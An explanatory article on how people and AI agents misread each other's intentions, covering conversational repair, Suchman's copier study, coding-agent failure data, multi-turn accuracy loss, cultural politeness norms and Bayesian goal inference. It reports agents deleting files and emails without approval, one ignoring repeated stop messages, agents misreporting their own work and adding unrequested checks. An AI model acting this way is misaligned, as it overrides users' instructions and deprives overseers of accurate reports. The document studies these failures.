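# How people and AI systems misread each other's intentions, and how the errors are detected and corrected

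## What does it mean for a person and an AI system to misread each other?

People who use AI systems act on estimates of what those systems know, can do and are trying to do. The systems respond based on something that works like an estimate of the person. A misreading occurs when an error in one party's estimate of the other's purpose, knowledge or state changes what the first party does. Linguists, conversation analysts and designers of machines have studied such errors. They do more harm when the AI system is an agent, meaning one that uses tools to act over many steps, for example by editing files or sending messages. Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

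Suppose a user tells an AI agent, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." The agent finds forty files that other programs produced, including some exported reports, and permanently deletes them all. The user, who wanted to delete the clutter but keep the reports, concludes that the agent ignored instructions.

An instruction is what a person explicitly asks for, and an intention is what the person wants done. The agent followed the instruction, since permanent deletion is one way of cleaning up and an exported report is a generated file, but it missed the intention. The user then misread the agent by mistaking a wrong guess for disobedience. That second error matters in practice because someone who suspects disobedience will repeat the order more firmly instead of supplying the missing fact about the reports.

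In *Agent deletes critical files without confirmation*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user described asking whether any changes were no longer needed and "can be deleted now". The assistant took the question as permission and deleted a 16-megabyte database dump. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted users' complaints about agents into 23 kinds. They distinguish "instruction violation", where an agent disregards an explicit instruction, from taking a consequential step without asking. They also argue that some room for error is unavoidable because people delegate in broad terms and so give the agent discretion. A request is underspecified when it leaves open a choice that matters to the person who made it.

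Besides misreading each other's purpose, a person and an AI system can misread each other's knowledge, abilities or emotional state. The agent might understand what the user wants but wrongly assume the user knows that the delete command bypasses the recycle bin. The user might wrongly assume that the agent can restore whatever it deletes. If the user then types a curt "fine", the system might respond as if the user were satisfied. More detail about the folder would not have prevented any of these three errors.

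### Misunderstanding as a divergence in meaning

A usable definition has to say when a difference in interpretation is big enough to count. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, a synthesis of work from nine fields, writes $M$ for the meaning a speaker sought to communicate and $\widehat{M}$ for the meaning the listener reconstructed. A misunderstanding exists when

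$$d(M,\widehat{M}) \geq \tau$$

where $d$ measures how far apart the two meanings are and $\tau$ is the threshold at which the gap becomes material. Consequence fixes the threshold. The gap is material if it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion from the one the speaker sought. An agent that wrongly supposes the user is short of disk space, and for that reason does precisely what the user wanted, has not crossed it. Abbaschian offers no procedure for computing $d$ or $\tau$ in a particular case, so the formula disciplines a judgement that somebody still has to make.

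The definition excludes ambiguity and disagreement. Ambiguity is a property of a message, and it becomes a misunderstanding only when the listener settles on a reading the speaker did not intend. A listener who understands a request but rejects it is disagreeing. The definition also doesn't depend on whether anyone has noticed the misunderstanding, since otherwise it would stop being one as soon as someone did. Abbaschian instead classifies each misunderstanding as undetected by either party, detected but unresolved, or detected and resolved. A large divergence may be easier to detect because it produces visible inconsistencies, while a small one can leave the exchange looking entirely ordinary.

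On the listener's side the model is Bayesian. Given a received signal $Y$ and background knowledge and assumptions $K$, the listener weighs each candidate meaning $m$ by

$$p(m \mid Y, K) \propto p(Y \mid m, K)\, p(m \mid K),$$

that is, by how well the words fit that meaning and how likely the meaning was beforehand. The listener can then pick the likeliest meaning, or the one with the lowest expected cost, and the two can differ. Say the agent gives "delete" a probability of 0.7 and "sort and keep" 0.3, and say wrongly deleting is a hundred times as costly as wrongly keeping. Deleting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30 and keeping one of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the agent should keep the files even though deletion is the likelier reading. But the probabilities are the listener's own. An agent that puts 0.999 on "delete" gets 0.1 against 0.999, deletes, and finds nothing amiss in the arithmetic.

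Abbaschian then sorts the causes of misunderstanding by what they do. Eight mechanisms mainly generate a divergence where there was none, two mainly amplify one that already exists, and one governs whether anybody detects and repairs it. Applied to the Downloads folder, they might look like this:

| Role | Mechanism | In the Downloads case |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Intent underspecification | The user has not yet decided what should happen to old reports |
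| Generate | Common-ground overestimation | The user assumes the agent knows that no other copies exist |
| Generate | Perspective-taking failure | The agent has a note that the user keeps exports, and does not apply it |
| Generate | Encoding ambiguity | "Clean up" fits both deleting and sorting |
| Generate | Referential misalignment | By "generated files" the user means installer leftovers, and the agent includes reports |
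| Generate | Presupposition mismatch | The request takes for granted that the folder holds generated files; it holds none, and the agent finds something to fit |
| Generate | Pragmatic inference failure | The agent misses the implied "and keep anything I might need" |
| Generate | Illocutionary force mismatch | The user asks what could go, and the agent treats the question as an order |
| Amplify | Channel and medium distortion | A short summary omits the names of the deleted files |
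| Amplify | Attributional distortion | The user puts the loss down to an agent that disregards orders |
| Govern detection | Repair failure | Neither party checks before the files are gone |

At Tenerife in 1977, the crew of a departing aircraft radioed that they were "now at takeoff", meaning that they had begun the takeoff roll. The controller thought the aircraft was waiting at the takeoff point. The wording caused the misunderstanding, fog and a voice-only channel made it worse, and the rest of the exchange didn't expose it. The aircraft hit another on the runway, and 583 people died.

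The roles matter because they call for different remedies. Clearer requests, for example, don't help when a channel hides results. But the evidence for the taxonomy is still preliminary. Ten of its eleven mechanisms have a "high" rating, but the rating reflects how many research traditions support a mechanism, and how often each one occurs is unknown. Five of the nine worked cases are invented, and no one has yet tested whether independent coders would assign the same mechanisms to the same episodes.

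### Common ground, implied meaning and repair

Common ground is what both parties know and know that they share. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described in 1991 how people build it during conversation, through acknowledgements and clarifications, until they understand each other well enough for the purpose at hand. The requirement that both know they share it is the harder one to meet. The agent may have read every file name in the folder, and the user may know all about the reports, yet neither may have any reason to think the other knows. Abbaschian stresses that people readily take silence for agreement, so an exchange can seem to confirm a shared understanding that does not exist.

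Common ground also lets people leave things out. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners expect a speaker to be as informative as necessary, truthful, relevant and clear, and that they use these expectations to work out meanings beyond the literal words. For example, someone who answers an invitation with "I've got a class at noon" has declined it. Similarly, a person who asks a colleague to tidy a shared folder doesn't need to add that the accounts should be kept. These inferences depend on background assumptions, and when the two parties hold different ones, the same reasoning leads the listener to a meaning the speaker did not intend.

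Repair is the process of noticing and correcting a misunderstanding. Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks, founders of the study of recorded conversation, described it in 1977 as an organised system with a general preference for speakers correcting themselves. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* divides any repair into a trouble source, an initiation and a completion. When the listener initiates the repair, the conversation pauses for a short exchange about the trouble, then resumes.

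Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, measured how often listeners ask speakers to repeat, clarify or confirm what they said. They filmed informal talk among families and friends in twelve languages, including Argentine Sign Language, from eight language families. They found 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Listeners in every language used three types of request: an open request ("Huh?"), a request about one part of what was said ("Who?"), and a request to confirm an interpretation ("She had a boy?"). They tended to choose the most specific type they could, which saves the speaker work.

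The figure includes only problems that a listener flagged, some of which were failures to hear. It therefore measures how often people seek corrections rather than how often they misunderstand each other, and it leaves out misunderstandings that nobody noticed. People also may not flag problems as often when they talk to machines. In a 2016 experiment by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, which Abbaschian reviews, people conversed with a chatbot either through text or through a human who spoke its words. They initiated repair less often in text, and even less often when they knew that a program had produced the words.

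People, too, leave misunderstandings unrepaired for different reasons. *We're running out of fuel* names three factors: whether the parties are aware of the problem, how serious its consequences are for them, and how much trouble it would be to repair. The title comes from Avianca Flight 52, whose first officer used those words to air traffic control in 1990 instead of the standard emergency call. The controller replied "Okay" and inferred that there was no life-threatening emergency, and the plane crashed. Both sides would have done almost anything to fix the misunderstanding had they known of it. At the other extreme, a café customer orders English breakfast tea, hears the server ask "That was Earl Grey?", and says "Right", having noticed the mistake but chosen to let it go.

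To notice that the other party has misunderstood, a person or an AI system has to estimate what that party thinks. The ability to estimate what another party believes, wants and intends is called theory of mind, and it is mutual when each party does this for the other. *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* (Wang and Goel, 2024) describes how this could work between a person and an AI system. The system interprets the user from their words and actions. The user infers from the response how the system has interpreted them, and reacts. The system then revises its interpretation, and should tell the user that it has. These estimates can be nested, so that a user acts on a guess about how the system believes the user sees it.

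This is mostly a framework for research, with evidence for parts of it. Wang, Goel and colleagues ran an automated teaching assistant for ten weeks in an online class of about 376 students. They found that features of the students' questions, such as length and readability, correlated with how intelligent, likeable and humanlike the class judged the assistant to be. So a system could in principle pick up clues to what its users think of it. The study did not address whether acting on those clues reduces misreadings.

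### The photocopier at Xerox

The founding study of how people and machines misread each other is *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a thesis that became a well-known book in 1987. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman examined a large Xerox photocopier with a built-in adviser, which its makers called an expert help system, to learn what "interaction" with such a machine amounted to.

A user answered the adviser's on-screen questions about the originals and the copies wanted. The program used the answers to select a plan, which it displayed as instructions, one step at a time. Sensors registered certain changes, such as a closed cover, a document in a tray or a choice on the screen. After each change, the program checked the final step of the plan, worked back to whatever requirement was still unmet, and displayed the instruction for it. The designers assumed that anyone following the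 instructions was carrying out the plan.

Suchman filmed first-time users, some of them in pairs because people who have to cooperate explain themselves aloud. The transcripts have four columns: what the users said and did that the sensors could not register, what the sensors did register, what the machine displayed, and the designers' rationale for displaying it. The transcripts show that the machine had access to the users' behaviour only "through a key-hole", and that its sensors could not register most of what made that behaviour intelligible.

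Two users wanted a copier to make five two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier first had to make a single loose master copy, so it produced one page and displayed the next instruction. The users, who expected five, decided that something had gone wrong and tried to fix a procedure that was working. Suchman calls this a false alarm. In the opposite case, which she calls a garden path, two users with a document of several loose pages put only the first page in the feeder. The sensors detected paper, the copier made four copies of that page, and the screen showed that the copies were done. One user asked, "So it made four of the first?" Any bystander who knew the copier would have caught the mistake then, but the copier had no way to detect the question.

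In a third case, the users thought "document cover" meant the whole hinged unit for bound documents, and closed that. This returned the machine to its starting state, so the program displayed the earlier instruction to open the unit. The users mistook the repeated instruction for the next step and took it as confirmation that they had done the last one correctly. The users' actions and the program's response were both reasonable given the information available to each.

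Suchman mainly criticized the assumption that a plan can stand in for what a person is doing, but that assumption and the system's poor sensors make each other worse. In Suchman's later account, which Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* quotes, the system had too little access to people's actions to follow them just by assuming a plan. Current agents have access to much more. A user can type the complaint about the missing copies, and the agent can open the files in question. The limit is now the context window, the stretch of text that a language model can take into account at one time, which leaves out whatever the user has not said and the agent has not looked up.

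The user also sees only part of what the agent is doing. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of user reports about agents that damaged files, an agent may ask for approval to run a harmless-looking build command with a prompt that doesn't show what the command will do to the disk. In one report, the agent said "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

### What "intends" means when said of a machine

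Suchman compared the two sides of the exchange "without ascribing intent in any way" to the copier. Words like "intends" are harder to avoid when describing agents, but they are harmless if we mean something modest by them. Saying that an agent intends to free disk space means that this goal predicts and explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do. We would then expect the agent to start with the largest files and leave a folder of tiny ones alone. "Believes" works the same way, and using either word like this assumes nothing about consciousness.

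The standard for people is similar in this respect. Abbaschian does not claim access to a speaker's private mental state either, and requires evidence of the intended meaning from a correction, a later action, or the person's own account. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, resembles such an account. It is useful evidence, but the model generates that text too, and an explanation can be wrong about the behaviour it explains.

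In this sense, the agent in the Downloads folder intended to delete the reports, since it selected them and ran the command. Whether it also intended to override the user is a separate question that can be tested separately. An agent that had only misread the request should keep the reports once it knows that the user needs them.

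## Why do AI systems misread what people want?

Most misreadings happen because the AI system lacks information. The user left out a detail, the system never opened the relevant file, or an earlier rule dropped out of the text it works from, and the system acted on the interpretation that seemed most likely. Sometimes the user stated the wish plainly, but the system did what it usually does instead. The best evidence of how common each cause is comes from programming, because coding agents leave detailed logs and programmers put their complaints in writing.

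### Complaints from 20,574 coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding-agent sessions from 1,639 repositories (shared folders that each hold a software project). Developers had published 14,789 of these using a logging tool called SpecStory. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers had agreed to share. Some developers worked alongside the agent in a code editor. Others gave it commands from a terminal, where they tend to delegate larger pieces of work.

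An episode counted only if the developer visibly objected or made a correction. The language model GPT-5.4 read each session in full and described each breakdown with supporting quotations. It needed the full session because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. This produced 29,896 candidates, but many were wrong because the model had flagged behaviour that no developer minded or blamed the agent for problems that depended on files outside the log. The researchers ran a second pass to test whether the quotations supported each claim, which left 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of these and accepted 93%. They also searched 30 sessions for episodes the method had missed and rated its coverage at 1.77 out of 2.

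An episode could have more than one label. Agents broke an explicit constraint in 38.33% of episodes, for example by expanding a minimal database change into a full migration, and misread the developer's intent in 26.95%. The user in the Downloads example confused these two errors. Agents also misreported their own work in 22.58% of episodes, wrote faulty code in 17.82%, misdiagnosed the state of the project in 11.56%, went beyond the request in 10.20% and issued malformed commands in 2.87%.

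Tang and colleagues also assigned causes:

| Cause | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clearly received instruction | 36.49% | The agent keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it not to |
| Impossible to determine from the log | 26.85% | Common when the agent writes faulty code or wrongly reports success |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.36% | The developer asks for pagination, and the agent builds infinite scroll |
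| Acting before gathering enough information | 11.11% | The agent treats a fault in one file as a cache problem |
| Expanding the scope | 9.47% | The agent takes a request for an explanation as permission to edit |
| Losing earlier context | 4.30% | The agent deletes something the developer had asked it to keep |
| A default overriding a stated constraint | 2.44% | The agent adds safety checks to a script that was supposed to be minimal |

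These labels are among the weaker parts of the study. Two human annotators agreed on the cause 65% of the time, and the model that labelled the full set matched their reconciled answer 72% of the time. The largest category covers clear instructions that the agent failed to follow for no other visible reason, so it describes the failure more than it explains it. The cause is clearer for episodes of misread intent. Underspecified requests account for 44.10% of them, or about 12% of all episodes.

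Episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Some of that decline may reflect a shift toward terminal sessions, which are concentrated in the later months and have fewer episodes per message than editor sessions (0.051 against 0.132). Misread intent also shrank as a share of all episodes, but its share showed no significant trend within either type of session. The share of broken constraints grew in both.

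A session was also more likely to contain an episode if the previous session in the same repository had one (51.9% versus 33.6%). Misunderstandings may carry over between sessions, but some projects are harder than others and some developers complain more, and either would produce the same gap. The evidence for carryover is stronger for malformed commands, which recurred at about four times the rate expected by chance, as they would if nobody had fixed a fault in the project's setup.

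The only harm in most episodes (90.50%) was wasted effort and lost trust, and just 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. Only 9.33% of episodes were visibly resolved in the logs. Of those, 91.49% needed the developer's pushback, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. These figures are weak evidence of how often agents catch their own mistakes, because an episode enters the sample only if the developer complained. Errors that the agent noticed first, or that the developer fixed without comment, would usually be missing from the data. The study also misses misreadings that nobody noticed, and it covers only developers willing to publish their logs.

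### Gaps that a plausible guess fills

The agent chose infinite scroll, which is a good way to break up a long list, but the developer wanted separate pages and had said nothing to rule out infinite scroll. According to Tang and colleagues, an agent that misreads intent typically understands the general request and fills in the rest with something sensible but wrong.

Clients who pay a lot for software leave such gaps too. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The opening requests left out critical requirements. The researchers told agents to ask about them before writing any code, and a simulated client answered from the full requirements. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, then passed all the tests on 67 of the tasks.

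In a separate run, Li and colleagues quizzed each model on what the client wanted, and Astra scored 87.5%. A typical task had about five such questions, so if each answer had an independent 87.5% chance of being right, Astra would misunderstand something in about half the tasks. Plain coding errors presumably caused some of the 33 failures as well.

### Facts the system cannot see, or does not look at

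Sometimes the user doesn't know the missing fact either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that follows the request will charge customers twice. The owner obviously wants to charge them once, but hasn't realised that retrying could charge them again.

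Liu and colleagues examined 100 sessions from SWE-chat and found that 56% of opening instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added afterwards, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project. It would presumably have had to ask about the other 48%, or wait for the user to mention them.

They then built 64 tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover by reading files and records or by running the code. They ran each task once with a full specification and once with the kind of partial request a real owner might write. With the partial request, the success rates of eight leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by 53. The test is severe because success means meeting all five requirements, and in 39% of the tasks the partial request covers none of them. Still, the agent always had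 access to the evidence it needed. In most failed runs, it never opened the decisive record, or fixed the reported case but missed the general rule behind it, or ran an experiment and ignored the output.

An AI agent can lack information because it exists only in the user's head, in which case access to more files won't help. It can also fail to look at information it has access to, such as a payment log it could have opened. Tang and colleagues found the same failure in real sessions. When agents misdiagnosed a project, the most common cause was acting too early, which accounted for 41.01% of those episodes.

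### Information that arrives in pieces

Researchers can't tell from logs what would have happened if the user had explained everything at the start. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting 600 complete instructions into fragments. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact per message. If the user has given the hourly rate and the target but hasn't mentioned melting, the model might answer three hours. When the user adds the melting rate, which works out to 8 snowballs an hour, the net gain drops to 12 an hour and the model should change its answer to five hours.

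"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports tests of 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries. Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces than when it came in a single message. The average relative loss was 39%, though the paper's introduction describes the drop as 90% to 65%, or 25 percentage points. Models that received the same pieces all at once, as a list, kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces doesn't explain the drop. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction across just two messages was enough to hurt performance.

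Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues repeated each conversation ten times and compared a model's best runs with its worst. Compared with results from complete instructions, the best runs scored only 16% lower, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled. They found four contributing patterns: models answered before they had enough information, built on their own wrong answers, gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and wrote long replies full of assumptions, which they could later mistake for the user's requests.

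The simulated user makes it hard to say how large the effect is in practice. Laban and colleagues think their figures are underestimates, because their simulated user eventually supplies every necessary fact and real users may not. But Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the simulated user doesn't correct the model's false assumptions. A real person who hears "three hours" might well reply that the snowballs melt.

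Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) adapted four of the six task types and tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.73% when the whole task came in one message and 55.43% when it came in pieces. Luna's accuracy fell only from 96% to 93% in coding, but from 94.39% to 42.99% in database queries.

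Five of the eight models, from several developers and of very different sizes, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database problems when the information came in pieces. It would be a strange coincidence if such different models lost track of the user to nearly the same degree. Something in the tasks or the scoring, which counts only the final reply, may be limiting all the models' scores. If so, the 55.43% average understates how well current models follow a conversation.

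Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a user suggests a change and then drops it. Suppose someone is working out the cost of four bags, wonders about buying two, and decides to stay with four. The task hasn't changed, but accuracy was about 8 points lower than when the user never suggested a change. Roughly half of that drop also occurred when the user added a harmless clarification instead, so the extra text explains part of it. But 59.63% of the new errors contained the rejected proposal. Accuracy also dropped by 7.52 points when the proposal and its rejection appeared in a single message, so this confusion doesn't depend on a long exchange.

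Real users also change their minds permanently. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated conversations in which the user made six changes, each adding to, revising or switching the task. GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, but only from 86% to 80% on repairing real software. Some older models scored zero on the software tasks. At least one of them, GPT 5.1, often used up its allotted tool calls, so its zero partly reflects inefficient searching.

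Retrieving documents before answering doesn't remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), most systems that did this still lost accuracy when a question arrived as a series of clues rather than in a single message. Some found the right evidence but failed to use it. The loss isn't inevitable, though, since at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

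### An instruction that disappeared

The models in these tests still had the user's messages in their context window. During longer jobs, an agent can lose the instruction itself. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, gave an agent access to her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for running AI agents on a personal computer. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

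The real inbox was much larger. According to Yue, its size triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to fit the context window, and the instruction to wait got lost. The agent started deleting emails. Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone within about three minutes, but the agent carried on. She ran to the computer to stop it.

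Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes it as attempting to delete emails. One command in Yue's screenshot targets everything older than 15 February except messages on a list to keep.

Yue attributes the deletions to compaction, which is a plausible explanation. If the compacted summary keeps "sort out this inbox" but drops "wait for approval", the agent has a clear job and no reason to pause. The deletions would then be a misreading. But compaction doesn't explain why the agent also failed to act on the stop messages, which arrived after the deletions had begun.

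Annotators attributed only 4.30% of the episodes in the coding study to lost context, but the true share could be higher. A log normally shows the developer's instruction but may not show that the agent's software later dropped it. An annotator could then reasonably conclude that the agent had the instruction and failed to follow it, which would put the episode in the largest category instead.

### Defaults that override a stated wish

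Another possible cause in Yue's case, suggested by someone on X, is that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's reply that she had already deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed something. An agent's general settings can lead it to act even when a particular request calls for restraint.

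Other defaults come from what the model learned in training. Tang and colleagues describe agents that refused to use an available AI model because their knowledge was out of date, and one that declined to take a screenshot although it had a tool to do so. Other agents were asked to keep scripts minimal but added checks for data the developer had already validated. Agents add extra checks by default because they are usually good practice.

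When an agent follows its own default despite a stated constraint, it is not filling a gap, because the developer has already said what they want. A more detailed request would not obviously help. Tang and colleagues attribute only 4.91% of broken constraints to a default, against 73.68% to an unexplained failure to follow instructions. The two must be hard to tell apart, though, because one can rarely tell from a log why an agent preferred its own approach.

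### Training that rewards an immediate answer

An agent that isn't sure what the user wants could simply ask. *Intent Mismatch* offers an explanation of why models so often guess. Developers train models to be helpful, partly by using human judgements of their replies, and this process tends to penalise evasive answers. A model therefore does better by imagining a typical user and answering for that person than by repeatedly asking for more information. When the real user isn't typical, the model confidently answers the wrong question. (How such assumptions about a person turn into a wrong estimate of their goals is the subject of the next section.)

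Liu, Zhu and their co-authors did not test this argument about incentives by varying how a model was trained, but models' behaviour is consistent with it. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), models scored 96.09% on requests they could answer directly, and did badly where they should have asked for clarification or followed up. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models worked on underspecified office tasks with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

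Training is only part of the explanation, because the same model asks for clarification more or less often depending on its harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools. In *AM-Bench* (2026), the rate of asking varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, with standard deviations of 7.4 and 3.9 percentage points. A company that wants its agent to ask more questions may therefore be able to make some of that change through the harness, without retraining the model.

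*Intent Mismatch* also makes the stronger claim that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap by themselves, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intention. This is true when a user never mentions that the exported reports matter, but it doesn't explain Laban's results well, because the simulated user there has normally revealed all the facts by the last message.

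*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to answer a request given piecemeal as well as one given all at once, and recovered 75 to 100% of the performance lost in piecemeal conversations. The smallest model lost some of its ability on complete requests. The recovery shows that much of the loss comes from how models handle information they already have. It doesn't prove that earlier training caused the problem, since training can also fix faults it didn't create.

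### Culture, language, expertise and disability

Any "typical user" belongs to a particular culture, and cultures differ in what counts as a plain statement. In taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness, people often say something other than what they mean. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time," but the passenger is expected to insist on paying. Similarly, someone who declines a cup of coffee may be expecting a second offer. An AI assistant organising a dinner for an Iranian host might take polite refusals as final and drop guests who wanted to come.

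Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues wrote 450 role-play scenarios for *We Politely Insist* (2025), based on academic and cultural references, and had five native Persian speakers review them. Persian norms call for taarof in 70% of the scenarios, and it would be out of place in the rest. Five models each played one of the speakers, and GPT-4 judged whether their replies met the expected norm. Its judgments matched human ones on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

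When the situation called for taarof, the models replied appropriately in 34 to 42% of cases, compared with 81.8% for native Persian speakers, 60.0% for people who grew up with Persian as a heritage language, and 42.3% for non-Iranians. Each of these groups had only 11 people. When directness was appropriate, the models did much better, at 76 to 93%. Replies could be polite without following the custom. A standard classifier rated 84.48% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations.

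The models can handle taarof better than those scores suggest. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's rose by 33.1 points. The English scenarios already gave Iran as the location, and removing it made little difference to the larger models' scores. Which customs these models applied seems to have depended on the language of the prompt rather than the stated location. This matters for Iranians who use AI systems in English, because they may still follow their own conventions while the system applies different ones.

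Only 25.5% of the benchmark's scenarios directly test misreading, by checking whether a model recognises a ritual phrase from the other speaker. The others require the model to begin or continue a polite exchange, which it could fail to do even if it understood the other person perfectly well. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also old by now. Further training on taarof considerably improved Llama 3's results, so newer models could well have closed some of the gap.

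Expertise also affects how people make requests. Laban and colleagues note that novices are worse at giving complete instructions from the start, so they probably suffer more than experts when a system answers too early. A beginner may also ask for the wrong remedy, as the shop owner did with the payment retries. An engineer who had read the payment log might ask for the same module with a check for completed charges. The agent would need to follow the engineer's request closely, but work out what problem the owner was trying to solve.

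An AI system that assumes a typical user can misread disabled people in the same way, though this is inferred from the argument above, not measured. Suppose a blind person who uses a screen reader, which speaks on-screen text aloud, asks an AI system to make a chart "easier to read". Larger labels and stronger colours would be a sensible guess for most users, but this person needs the numbers as text. They may see no reason to say so if the system already has a note that they use a screen reader.

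## How does a wrong model of a person lead to a wrong estimate of their goals?

A system that answers for a "typical user" relies on a model of the person, meaning the assumptions, explicit or not, that it uses to infer goals from what someone says or does. If those assumptions are wrong, the system can reason correctly from accurate observations and still infer the wrong goal, and more observations can make it more confident in that goal. Researchers have worked out the mathematics for simple cases where an observer sees someone choose among a few options. Language models don't normally run these calculations when they answer a question, but a standard method of training them uses the same formula.

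### From choices to goals

An observer can weigh possible goals in the same way that Abbaschian's listener weighs possible meanings. Bayes' rule combines a prior, or how likely each goal was beforehand, with a choice model, which gives the probability of each action for a person who has a particular goal:

$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here $g$ is a goal, $a$ is the observed action, and the sum runs over every goal $g'$ under consideration. Researchers call the method Bayesian inverse planning because it runs a model of planning backwards, from the action to the goals that might have produced it.

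The usual choice model assumes that people mostly pick the better option but sometimes slip:

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, U_g(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, U_g(a'))}$$

$U_g(a)$ is the utility of action $a$, or how much it is worth to someone with goal $g$. The sum runs over all available actions $a'$, and $\exp$ is the exponential function. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best. People who choose this way are called "Boltzmann-rational" or "noisily rational". They make large mistakes less often than small ones, and because their mistakes are random, they repeat one only by chance.

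### Three visits to café B

A person choosing between café A and café B walks to B three times because they believe A is closed. A is open, and an AI system watching them assumes they know that. Suppose the preferred café is worth 1 and the other 0, $\beta$ is 2, and the AI starts with even odds on which café the person prefers.

Someone who prefers B goes there with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 7.389/8.389 = 0.881$. Someone who prefers A goes to B with probability $1/8.389 = 0.119$. After one visit, the probability that the person prefers B is therefore

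$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.881}{0.5 \times 0.881 + 0.5 \times 0.119} = 0.881,$$

or 88%. For three visits, the AI multiplies the probabilities:

$$\frac{0.881^3}{0.881^3 + 0.119^3} = \frac{0.6833}{0.6833 + 0.0017} = 0.9975$$

The AI is now 99.75% sure that the person prefers B, although the visits give no evidence about preference. Anyone who thinks A is closed will go to B, whichever café they like better, so the probability should still be 50%. The AI observed every visit accurately and applied Bayes' rule correctly. Its only error was in the choice model, and each further visit multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong conclusion by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

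Now suppose the AI assigns a 20% probability to the person believing that A is closed, and assumes this belief would last through all three visits. A person with that belief goes to B every time. The probability of three visits to B is then $0.8 \times 0.6833 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.747$ if the person prefers B, and $0.8 \times 0.0017 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.201$ if they prefer A. The probability that the person prefers B is $0.747/(0.747 + 0.201)$, or about 79%.

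| Visits to B | "Prefers B", if the AI assumes the person knows A is open | "Prefers B", if the AI allows for the false belief | "Believes A is closed", if the AI allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 75% | 33% |
| 2 | 98% | 80% | 39% |
| 3 | 99.75% | 79% | 42% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 68% | 64% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 57% | 86% |

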